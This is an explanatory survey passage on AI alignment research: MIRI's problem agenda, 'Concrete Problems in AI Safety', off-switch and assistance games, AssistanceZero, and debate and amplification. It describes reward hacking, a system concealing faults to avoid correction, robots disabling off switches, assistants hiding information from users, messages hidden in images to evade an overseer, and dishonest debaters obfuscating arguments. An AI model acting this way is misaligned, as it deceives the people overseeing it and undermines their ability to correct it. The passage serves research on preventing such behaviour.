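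Taylor was not confident that all three were true, but she thought them plausible enough to deserve about as much attention as the most likely alternatives. She hoped that task-directed systems would be enough to prevent a global catastrophe, after which people could work on more ambitious designs with less time pressure. People at MIRI saw starting from machine learning as planning for a bad case. A commenter in the forum discussion *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case* called the scenario relatively pessimistic because it leaves little time for alignment research and assumes systems no more principled than modern deep learning.

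The eight areas are easiest to understand from examples, most of which come from Taylor and her colleagues.

| Research area | Aim | Example of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive ambiguity identification | Notice when the training data leave the answer open, and ask | A cat detector has seen only house cats and dogs, and meets a wild cat |
| Robust human imitation | Do a hard task as a person would | An imitator adds inhuman details too subtle for its judge to notice |
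| Informed oversight | Help the overseer to assess an action | A system plagiarises a story, which is easier than catching the plagiarism |
| Generalisable environmental goals | Change the world, not just the sensor readings | A system puts a photograph of a sandwich in front of its camera |
| Conservative concepts | Avoid odd cases that technically qualify | A system makes tiny burritos because they are cheap |
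| Impact measures | Avoid large unintended side effects | A system builds a house from materials it strips from the neighbours' houses |
| Mild optimisation | Stop when the goal is achieved well enough | A system spends every resource on making sure it really made 1,000 paper clips |
| Averting instrumental incentives | Remove reasons to deceive operators or gather resources | A system conceals a fault in its objective so that nobody will change it |

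Taylor and colleagues accepted only solutions that would keep working for far more capable systems. They excluded methods that work because the system hasn't yet discovered some fact or strategy. They wanted guarantees such as "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", a much stricter standard than a good average score on held-out data.

### Learning when to ask

Taylor and colleagues introduce ambiguity identification with a well-known parable in which the US army trained a network to distinguish Soviet from American tanks. The network did suspiciously well, but it only had to judge brightness, because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all those of American tanks on a cloudy one. A better classifier would have detected that its training data included no American tanks in sunshine and requested a label for such an image.

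Most existing methods did not offer a strong enough guarantee. Many assume that new data will resemble the old, which stops being true if the Soviets start disguising their tanks once the classifier is in use. Another method guarantees that its set of possible answers will include the right one about 95% of the time, which is too little when a single error could be a disaster. "Knows what it knows" learning, or KWIK, which Li, Littman and Walsh introduced in 2008, avoids both weaknesses. It is a game with these rules:

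1. The learner starts with a set of hypotheses. Each one gives, for every possible input, the probability that a person would label it "yes". One of the hypotheses is true, but the learner does not know which.
2. In each round a new input arrives, which need not resemble the earlier ones.
3. The learner may state a probability. If this is wrong by more than a small margin ε, the learner loses the whole game.
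4. Instead of answering, the learner may say "I don't know", and then it sees a person's label for that input.
5. The learner has to avoid losing while saying "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

A simple strategy is to keep every hypothesis that fits the labels so far, and to answer only when they all agree. Suppose the learner must decide whether a tank is American, and has four hypotheses (invented here to fit the parable). A tank might count as American if it is an American type, if the picture is dark, if both are true, or if at least one is true. All four hypotheses fit the army's photographs.

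| New picture | Type | Dark | Both | At least one | What the learner does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American tank, sunny day | yes | no | no | yes | Asks, hears "yes", drops "dark" and "both" |
| Soviet tank, cloudy day | no | – | – | yes | Asks, hears "no", drops "at least one" |
| Another American tank, sunny day | yes | – | – | – | Answers "yes" |

Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, because hypotheses that disagree cannot all be right. A learner that starts with four can therefore ask at most three questions. If people's labels are partly random, each label is weaker evidence and the learner has to ask more questions, but it can still win with high probability if the set of hypotheses is small.

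The guarantee depends on the first rule, that one of the hypotheses is true, which researchers call the realizability assumption. Suppose the army wants its classifier to count captured American tanks as Soviet. None of the four hypotheses allows for that. After two questions only "type" is left, so no other hypothesis can disagree with it, and the learner calls a captured tank American without asking. Taylor thought real systems would always lack a true hypothesis, because the actual universe is too big to be one of the hypotheses a learner can represent. A variant of KWIK tolerates some missing hypotheses, but the number of questions it asks can grow exponentially with the number of features in the data. Efficient versions of the original exist only for very simple sets of hypotheses, which do not include neural networks.

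Taylor tried a weaker assumption. Let Q(f) be the probability that the learner gives to f, one particular way of labelling all inputs, and let P(f) be the probability that the correct but unknown beliefs would give it. She required only a "grain of truth":

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k for every f

If k is 10, the learner can consider a labelling ten times less likely than it should, but it cannot rule out anything that the correct beliefs allow. Early results suggested that a learner could do fairly well under this assumption and avoid catastrophic errors in at least some settings. These results did not lead to a method for practical systems.

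### Not trying too hard

Mickey's broom illustrates the need for mild optimisation, because it keeps pouring to become slightly more certain that the cauldron is full. Having a system stop searching once it finds a plan with a 99.9% chance of success doesn't ensure a modest plan, because it may find an extreme one first. Taylor and colleagues imagine a system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paper clips. If the first plan it finds is to make as many as physically possible, that plan may well pass the 99.9% threshold.

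In 2015 Taylor had proposed a different rule called quantilisation. A quantiliser ranks its possible actions by their chance of success and picks one at random from the top 1%. Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely actions, and the highest-scoring one is a disastrous loophole. A maximiser always takes it. A quantiliser chooses among the best 100, so it takes the loophole once in 100 tries, compared with once in 10,000 for a blind draw from the whole pool. The rule never makes any action more than 100 times as likely as a blind draw would, so if blind draws are safe enough, the quantiliser is fairly safe too. It is hard, though, to find a pool where a blind draw is harmless and yet about one action in a hundred accomplishes the task. This seems feasible for moving a box, but random actions are very unlikely to cure cancer.

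### Accidents with a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective or task in mind, but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They chose this framing because public debate had concentrated on extreme scenarios with superintelligent agents. They thought that discussing accidents didn't require such scenarios, and that relying on them led to imprecise speculation. They preferred problems that researchers could test in existing systems, and expected these to matter more as systems became more autonomous.

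"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrates its problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices, and groups them by what the designer got wrong. In two of the problems, the objective is wrong. The first is negative side effects. For example, the robot may knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster. The second is reward hacking. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can switch off its vision. If the designer notices that more cleaning uses more bleach and rewards bleach use, the robot can pour bleach down the drain.

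Scalable oversight is the problem of a designer who can recognise good work but can't check it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but its owners don't have time to answer a question about every object. The last two problems, safe exploration and distribution shift, arise during learning even if the objective is right. Safe exploration means that a robot experimenting with mopping techniques should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. Distribution shift means that a robot trained in factories may use harsh chemicals in an office, or wash the office pets with soap.

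Amodei and colleagues argue that these five mistakes have general causes, and so are not just unrelated errors that each designer could avoid by being more careful. For example, a robot perceives only part of the office, so any reward based on what it perceives is an imperfect measure of cleanliness. If so, general methods might help many designers at once. A riskier assumption is that methods tested on weak systems will carry over to strong ones. They acknowledge one exception. To catch reward hacking, a developer could leave a deliberate loophole as a trip wire and stop any agent that uses it, but a sufficiently capable agent might recognise the trip wire and cheat somewhere else.

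### The same worry as two research problems

To limit side effects, Taylor and colleagues look for a measure of impact that they can subtract from a system's score. Armstrong and Levinstein propose describing the world by a few important features and comparing what is likely to happen to them if the system acts with what is likely if it does nothing. Suppose a system earns 10 points for building a house for a family, construction counts as an impact of 2, and the change in the family's life counts as 5. The system scores 3 if the family moves in, but 8 if it builds the house and locks them out. Taylor and colleagues suggest exempting the effects of the finished house, but that would also exempt its later collapse from bad design.

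Amodei and colleagues consider similar measures and find similar faults. A robot that avoids any change from the starting state would also try to stop people from changing things. Comparing its actions with doing nothing is better, but doing nothing can cause harm, for instance when the robot is carrying a heavy box. They also consider penalising empowerment, a measure of how precisely an agent can control its surroundings. A button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can only press it or not. An agent penalised for empowerment might also destroy a vase now so that it no longer has the option of breaking it later.

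Amodei and colleagues then propose an experiment that doesn't require a finished definition of impact. A simulated agent has to move a block through a room full of vases without being told to avoid them. The vases move between trials so that the agent can't memorise a safe route. Researchers can compare methods by counting the broken vases, as they would compare scores on any benchmark. The weakness is that the room contains only side effects its builders thought of, whereas people want an impact measure because they can't list every side effect in advance. The room also has no good side effects, like the family moving into the house, so a method that suppresses good consequences along with bad ones could still get a perfect score. Amodei and colleagues regard the room as a first step, before tests in real environments and eventually on entirely new tasks.

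The two groups also approached reward hacking differently. Both discuss the delusion box, a device that lets an agent feed itself false observations. Amodei and colleagues want to build such boxes into many simulated environments and see which agents still pursue the goal outside the box. Taylor and colleagues instead try to define a goal that a delusion box cannot satisfy. In their example, the goal is a sandwich. The system summarises each state of the world as a short list of numbers, and values a state more highly the closer its numbers are to those of a state that certainly contains a sandwich. If the numbers have to predict future observations, a photograph of a sandwich gets different numbers from a real one, because moving the camera would show the difference. A perfect delusion box would still fool the system, since no later observation would expose it. They therefore add a rule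 that the numbers may change only slowly. Just before the system enters the box, it can still see that there is no sandwich, so its numbers are far from the goal and cannot jump there when it enters. Taylor and colleagues call this plausible, but they neither prove nor test it.

On oversight, Amodei and colleagues mostly want to reduce how much feedback an agent needs. They suggest showing an agent its reward in only 10% of episodes and measuring whether it learns almost as fast as one that always sees its reward. Taylor and colleagues ask what happens if the system might be deceiving its overseer. Suppose one program draws pictures of cats and hides encrypted messages in the images' least significant bits, which would otherwise be random. A second program that lacks the key cannot detect the messages, however intelligent it is. More feedback would not solve this, so Taylor and colleagues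 look for ways to train a system to report truthfully on its own work. They say they don't know what such a report should contain.

### What followed

MIRI's project lasted about a year. Its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire, two of the four authors, had left and that MIRI's research priorities had shifted. According to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki, MIRI cancelled the agenda when they left. That December, *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update* (2017) listed most of the project's problems as part of agent foundations.

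Progress had been slow even before the departures. The team had picked problems that seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong idea of how to solve them. The shutdown problem and logical uncertainty had conditions that a solution should meet, but nobody could state the problem of environmental goals precisely enough to recognise a solution. Taylor and colleagues had said much the same about conservative concepts.

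*Concrete Problems* became a standard reference. Raji and Dobbe, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), call its classification commonly cited and compare three of its problems with real cases to see what such frameworks omit. One gap is that the agenda defines accidents by the designer's intentions, which excludes systems that harm people while doing exactly what their designers wanted. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* still cited the agenda in 2025. The agenda probably succeeded partly because a machine learning researcher could start work on one of its experiments without accepting any forecast about smarter-than-human systems.

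Reward hacking remains unsolved. Amodei and colleagues predicted that it would become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, though their examples were then mostly evolved circuits and video game glitches. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a far more serious case. *Concrete Problems* had warned that an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with whatever computes its reward. It suggested isolating agents from their reward signal, but cautioned that such engineering would not catch every bug.

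Scalable oversight also remains an open problem, though researchers have since proposed aids for the overseer, such as debates between AI systems. The difficulty depends on the kind of work. Among OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts of 2026, a program can quickly check those with machine-checkable proofs, but a qualified mathematician has to read the arguments in the others. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems to need this slow, laborious kind of evaluation less often.

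## Assistance games: machines that are uncertain about what people want

The two agendas of 2016 mostly kept the fixed objective and looked for ways to limit the damage when it is wrong. Stuart Russell wanted to drop the fixed objective. He argues that people cannot write down everything they care about, so a machine should not treat any written objective as final. He proposes that the machine's only aim should be to satisfy people's preferences, and that it should start out uncertain about what these are and learn about them from what people do.

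Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which he and other academics founded at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2016. *Demanding and Designing Aligned Cognitive Architectures* (Holtman, 2021) contrasts Russell's call to rebuild the foundations of AI with *Concrete Problems*, which called for more safety research but not for new foundations. The assistance-game design is also relevant to Russell's dispute with LeCun about revising objectives, because it is meant to give a machine a reason to accept the revision.

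### One reward, known to one player

Russell had earlier helped develop inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person act and works out what reward she is maximising. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, identifies two flaws in using this method for alignment. If a person wants coffee, a robot that copied her reward would want coffee for itself, when it should want her to have coffee. The method also assumes that she acts as efficiently as possible, but someone teaching a robot to make coffee would slow down, explain the steps and show it where the spare beans are.

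They replace it with a game between a human and a robot, which has these parts:

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ stands for the human's preferences
- a probability distribution over starting states and values of θ, which both players know
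- a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less

Only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of strategies that together earn the most reward on average. Researchers now call such games assistance games.

The robot has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, because learning and teaching both raise the reward they share. In one example from the paper, a person values a paper clip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so if she ignores the robot she makes two staples. The robot then concludes that she prefers staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each, worth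 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best pair of strategies, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A robot that assumed she was only maximising the value of her own items would wrongly conclude that she valued paper clips and staples exactly equally.

Games in which two players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. Here the only private information is θ, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reduce the game to a problem with a single decision-maker, who tracks the probability the robot assigns to each value of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) exponentially reduced the computation required and dropped the assumption that the human is perfectly rational. A related method, inverse reward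 design, treats the reward a designer wrote as evidence about the one she meant. According to the overview *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), this method made reward hacking less likely in experiments.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to shutdown. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the human. The robot can disable its off switch and act, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while she decides whether to switch it off. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and she knows which.

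| Robot's choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the human lets the good action through and stops the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this holds whenever she judges correctly and the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. It holds even if the robot is fairly confident that the action is good. With probabilities of 0.9 for good and 0.1 for bad, acting is worth 7 and waiting is worth 9.

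Under utility indifference, MIRI's earlier approach, an agent has no reason to care whether anyone presses the button. The robot in this game has a reason to leave the switch alone, because the human's decision gives it information about the action. If she decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1 in the first example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Real people are somewhere between perfect judges and coins. Let the human make the wrong decision with probability p. She then lets the good action through with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth

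0.6 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.4 × 20 × p = 6 − 14p

Waiting is better than switching off if p is below 3/7, or about 0.43. In the second example, waiting is worth 9 − 11p and the alternative is to act, which is worth 7, so waiting is better only if p is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the human is wrong a quarter of the time (p = 0.25), the less confident robot in the first example waits, and the more confident one in the second disables its switch. A robot that is certain about the action's value will wait only for a human who never makes mistakes.

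Sometimes a robot should override a person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't make a robot safe just by making it as uncertain as possible about what people want, because it then couldn't identify useful actions to propose. In simulations, extra uncertainty gave the robot more reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had more actions to choose from.

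### Objections and replies

The robot works out the value of waiting from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but the designers have given the robot 0.9 and 0.1, and the human errs a quarter of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 7 and waiting 6.25, so it acts. Under the true probabilities, acting is worth −2 and waiting 2.5. If the robot's starting beliefs rule out the person's actual preferences, it faces the same realizability problem as KWIK learning. Russell and his co-authors agree that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct. Their advice that designers should represent uncertainty accurately restates the problem more than it answers it, and they leave the effects of a wrong model to future work.

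The robot also needs a model of how people err. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that errors become rarer as more is at stake, and that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls both assumptions typically unrealistic and works out the robot's choice for any pattern of beliefs and errors. Researchers still have to find out which pattern describes actual people, and behaviour alone may not reveal this. Someone who keeps losing at chess could be a weak player or could be losing on purpose to please a child, and the two explanations imply opposite preferences.

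Another objection is that deference may not last. As the robot learns what people want, it becomes more confident and may stop deferring, as the move from 0.6 to 0.9 in the example shows. Soares and colleagues at MIRI had a similar worry about agents that are uncertain of their goals. Russell and his co-authors reply that even a robot that knew a person's preferences exactly might lack some fact she knows about the world, and so choose something she knows to be disastrous. The off switch would still be useful then. This is a good reply for a household robot, but it is weaker for a smarter-than-human system, which would less often lack a fact that the person knows.

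They also accept that a robot that knows what is best should guard against human mistakes. This is correct by the game's standard, because the person gets more of what she wants. The danger is a robot that is confident and mistaken, so the objection about lasting deference is only as serious as the one about wrong beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise another difficulty. In their game, the robot can learn about the action only from the human's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. With the first set of numbers, a perfect source would let it score the full 6 points, more than it could get by waiting for a person who sometimes errs.

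### When the two players see different things

In the original game the human knows everything the robot knows, which is unlikely with a system more capable than she is. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber, Subramani and other CHAI researchers including Russell, drops this assumption. It gives the example of an assistant that has obtained code to delete a person's files. Only she knows which of two versions of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

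| Her system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, her best rule is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about the newer code and runs the older code without asking, because the older code can at worst fail harmlessly. So even an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's goals exactly can have a reason to act without asking her.

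Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less. In a variant with three versions of the system, the assistant always asks when she can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the whole number, the best strategy has the assistant run one type of code without asking. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, while the amount of oversight falls. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always ask without any loss, but Garber and colleagues show that letting it send only a few messages may also reduce deference. In these examples the person benefits on average when the assistant acts without asking, but an outside observer would have trouble distinguishing such an assistant from a misaligned one.

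An assistant may also have reasons to hide information. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) begins with an example in which an assistance game creates better incentives than RLHF. RLHF can reward a system for hiding error messages, since people rate its work more highly when they don't see them. In a comparable assistance game, the best strategy is to turn error logging on, so that the person doesn't run an experiment on a broken installation.

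But they also identify three incentives for an assistant to hide information. If an assistant knows which versions of a program are compatible with a person's computer but can't send her a message, it may delete the others from the list she sees. It may disguise the options in one choice to learn what she would prefer in a later one. It may also simplify a decision for someone who makes mistakes. In their example, one of two settings is better by either 1 point or 7, and the assistant can show a full manual or a summary that says only which is better. Under their model of human error, the person often picks wrongly when she learns from the manual that only 1 point is at stake. On average she gets about 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Free communication in both directions removes the first two incentives, but in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand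 them.

### A test in Minecraft

For years, assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, from a plan that the assistant cannot see. Both players gain a point when either of them correctly places or removes a block, and lose one when either does so incorrectly.

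Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The assistant did slightly better when they rewarded it only for its own blocks, but they warn that this reward could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building. Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, adapts AlphaZero. One network predicts both the finished house and the person's next action, and a search uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of moves.

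Training also required a simulated person. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and trained one model to imitate them. A second model combined imitation with planning and came closer to real builders' speed. They compared AssistanceZero with two other assistants, whose training they modelled on how companies train language models. They trained one to predict what the person would do next, and further trained the other to imitate an expert human helper.

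| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation and planning | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation and planning | Predicts the person | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
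| Imitation and planning | Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation and planning | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen volunteers then built houses with different helpers. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the assistant that imitated an expert 1.7, and a human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. When AssistanceZero had built the walls too high and a player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others, treating the correction as evidence about the goal, as an assistant should under the theory.

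The experiment also supports the objection about models of human error. Assistants trained with simulated people who maximised their reward did worst when paired with other simulated people, and the reward-maximising simulations predicted real players' actions poorly.

AssistanceZero shows that assistance games can be solved at a useful size, but it is weaker evidence about safety. The assistant had no off switch to disable. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare the assistant with full RLHF, because a rater would struggle to judge whether a step left was better than a step up. They could also compute the reward exactly during training because they had the plan of every house, but nobody has such a plan for human preferences in general.

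For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues propose treating each message in a conversation as a move in the game. One model would play a person with a task that the assistant has to discover, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would have a reason to ask questions, and less reason to deceive the simulated person, because the judge would know the real task. It would still gain from deceiving the judge. Laidlaw and colleagues assume that the judge is as capable as the assistant, but a more capable assistant could exploit the judge much as a system trained with RLHF can exploit a human rater.

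## Debate and amplification: helping people judge work they cannot check

RLHF works only as far as the rater can tell good work from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) look for a way to train systems on tasks that no rater can judge, such as designing a transit system or setting national economic policy. They call such tasks "beyond human scale". Judging the work by its results would take years, which is far too slow for training.

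In 2018 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind proposed three ways for AI systems to help the people who judge them: iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate.

### Dividing the question

In iterated amplification, a person who cannot answer a hard question divides it into easier ones and hands these to copies of the system in training. Each cycle has these steps:

1. The person receives a question and asks a subquestion that would help to answer it.
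2. A copy of the system answers the subquestion.
3. After several subquestions, the person combines the replies into an answer to the original question.
4. The system learns to predict, on its own, the answer that the person and the copies reached together.

At first the copies of the system answer at random, so it learns only what the person can answer alone. Once it can do that, the person can use it on parts of slightly harder questions, and the system learns those too. In one of Christiano and colleagues' test puzzles, the system gets a rule that sends each of 64 numbers to another number, and it must find where a number ends up after as many as 64 applications. A person with helpers who can apply the rule 32 times needs to ask them only where the number goes after 32 applications, and then where that result goes after 32 more. Six such doublings get from one application to 64. If all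 goes well, the finished system approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of the person.

On five puzzles of this kind, the system learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed tens of thousands of examples of how to divide a question. But a short program, rather than a person, divided the questions. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments therefore don't indicate whether people can divide real questions, such as which economic policy to adopt, into parts that copies can answer separately.

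*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) applies the same idea to evaluation. In recursive reward modelling, people first train an agent on tasks they can judge unaided. That agent then helps them judge a second, more capable agent, which helps them judge a third. Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. People would have to read a whole book to score each attempt, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do these jobs themselves, so they could judge whether an assistant has done them well.

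The scheme works only if judging work is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues also point out two weaknesses. If no assistant checks some quality of the novel, the new agent may sacrifice that quality to raise its score on the others. Each agent's mistakes could also cause larger mistakes in the next one, unless training dampens them. Later work on weak-to-strong generalisation drops the assistants and studies whether a strong model can do better than the weak supervisor that labelled its training data.

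### One question through a debate

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) while trying to understand amplification better. Two AI systems state their answers to a question and then take turns making short statements. A person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Amplification relies on a person to think of good subquestions, whereas in debate the opponent looks for the weak point. Developers need the debates only during training, and afterwards the system can answer without debating.

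*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One system writes a large change to a program, and its opponent claims that a certain function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The first system traces the function step by step. The opponent disputes one step, a call to a library of standard code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the production machines run a different version. A judge can look up the version number without reading the rest of the code.

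Irving and colleagues use a question about prime numbers to show how far this narrowing can go. To take invented numbers, suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are 18. Under the rules, she must split the range in half and give a count for each half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong, and Bob says which.

| Range in dispute | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | Half that Bob disputes |
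|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 and 8 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 2 and 2 | 49–56 |
| 49–56 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 49–52 |
| 49–52 | 1 | 0 and 1 | 51–52 |
| 51–52 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 51 |

Alice now has to claim that 51 is prime. The judge checks, finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and declares Bob the winner. Apart from that one check, the judge only had to add pairs of numbers. For the primes up to a billion, the debate would take about 30 splits.

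### What the theorem promises, and what it assumes

Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, generalizes this result. If the judge is a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, the questions it can answer alone form a class called P. If a system proposes an answer and the judge only has to check it, the class grows to NP. NP includes puzzles such as finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once, where a solution may be hard to find but is easy to check.

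Debate adds an opponent. With one statement from each side, Alice wins if she can make a statement x to which Bob has no reply y that changes the verdict. With more turns, the condition for Alice to win becomes

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

where q is the question, H is the judge's verdict, ∃ means "there is a statement" and ∀ means "for every reply". If the number of turns can grow polynomially, the formula covers all of PSPACE, the questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues' theorem is that for any such question one can choose a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play gives the right answer. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is much larger than P or NP, though nobody has proved it.

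Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because human judges are not programs and trained systems do not play perfectly. For debate to work in practice, at least these things have to be true:

- Lying is harder than refuting a lie.
- Training brings both debaters close to optimal play. It could instead go in circles, with honest debaters forgetting how to expose lies until one of them starts lying again.
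- The debaters are about equally strong. Developers can arrange this by using one model for both sides.
- Nobody can fake the evidence. Two systems can't usefully debate a coin toss if nobody ever shows the coin.
- The judge decides the last step correctly, even when the truth contradicts something the judge already believes.
- An honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument. The theorem guarantees this by giving both debaters unlimited computing power.

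The first assumption matters most. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) analyses a model in which the debaters know the truth and gain when the person picks their answer. With two debaters and two possible answers, both give the false answer if the evidence for it is even slightly more convincing, even though each slightly prefers the person to be right. The model is very stylised, but it shows that competition alone does not make debaters honest.

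Irving and colleagues tested the assumption on images of handwritten digits. Two programs each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge that could not see the rest of the image. With six pixels chosen at random, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. This fell to 74.4% when the liar could change its answer during the debate.

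Debate is harder to assess when the judge is human. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. One debater, Alice, says that the first mistake is on page 1729, and the debate narrows to one inference that the judge can check without knowing what its terms mean. They expected readers to be uneasy about this, and left the question of whether people can serve as judges to experiments.

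### Arguments too complicated to refute

Early experiments contradicted the assumption that an honest debater can find the flaw in a dishonest argument. Barnes reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater could split an easy question into claims so hard that an honest opponent could not tell which of them was false. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

An example from number theory shows why this problem is hard to fix. Suppose Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two huge primes. Bob runs a quick test and learns that the number isn't prime. Alice divides the possible divisors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and makes a separate claim for each range that it contains no divisor. Bob knows that exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody knows a practical way to find the divisors of such a number. If all the ranges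 are equally likely to contain the divisor, he has one chance in 100 of picking the false claim. The judge can't rule for Bob whenever he says that there must be a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest Bob could say the same about a number that really is prime.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by requiring a complete argument. Alice must write out every step in a form a careful person could check given enough time. Bob looks for a wrong step, and the judge examines only that one. The paper proves that the honest debater needs only a polynomial amount of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. If a system drafts a contract, for instance, a person has to read only a small, fixed number of sentences.

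Meeting this requirement takes a lot of work, because a system that writes a program would have to document how and why every piece of it works. For some correct answers, it may be impossible to produce a full argument of this kind. The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano later founded, studies the related problem of finding out what information a system has when its answers do not reveal it.

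The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, returns to short debates and gives Bob an easier job. He assigns a probability to each of Alice's claims instead of having to find the false one. Alice must then pick a claim and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she can't find one that is clearly wrong, Bob wins. In the example, he could give each of the 100 claims a probability of 99%. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either, so she can't show that any of his probabilities is wrong. Even if the claims were independent, the chance that all 100 are true would be only about 37%, so her argument fails.

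The drawback is that some correct arguments also fail. If the number really is prime, Bob's 99% is too low for every claim, but only by one percentage point, an error too small for Alice to exploit. An argument can win only if it is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. Alice would have to find a stable argument instead, and there may not be one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob still wins on average against false arguments when stability fails, so the protocol is less useful in those cases but still as safe.

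### Experiments with judges

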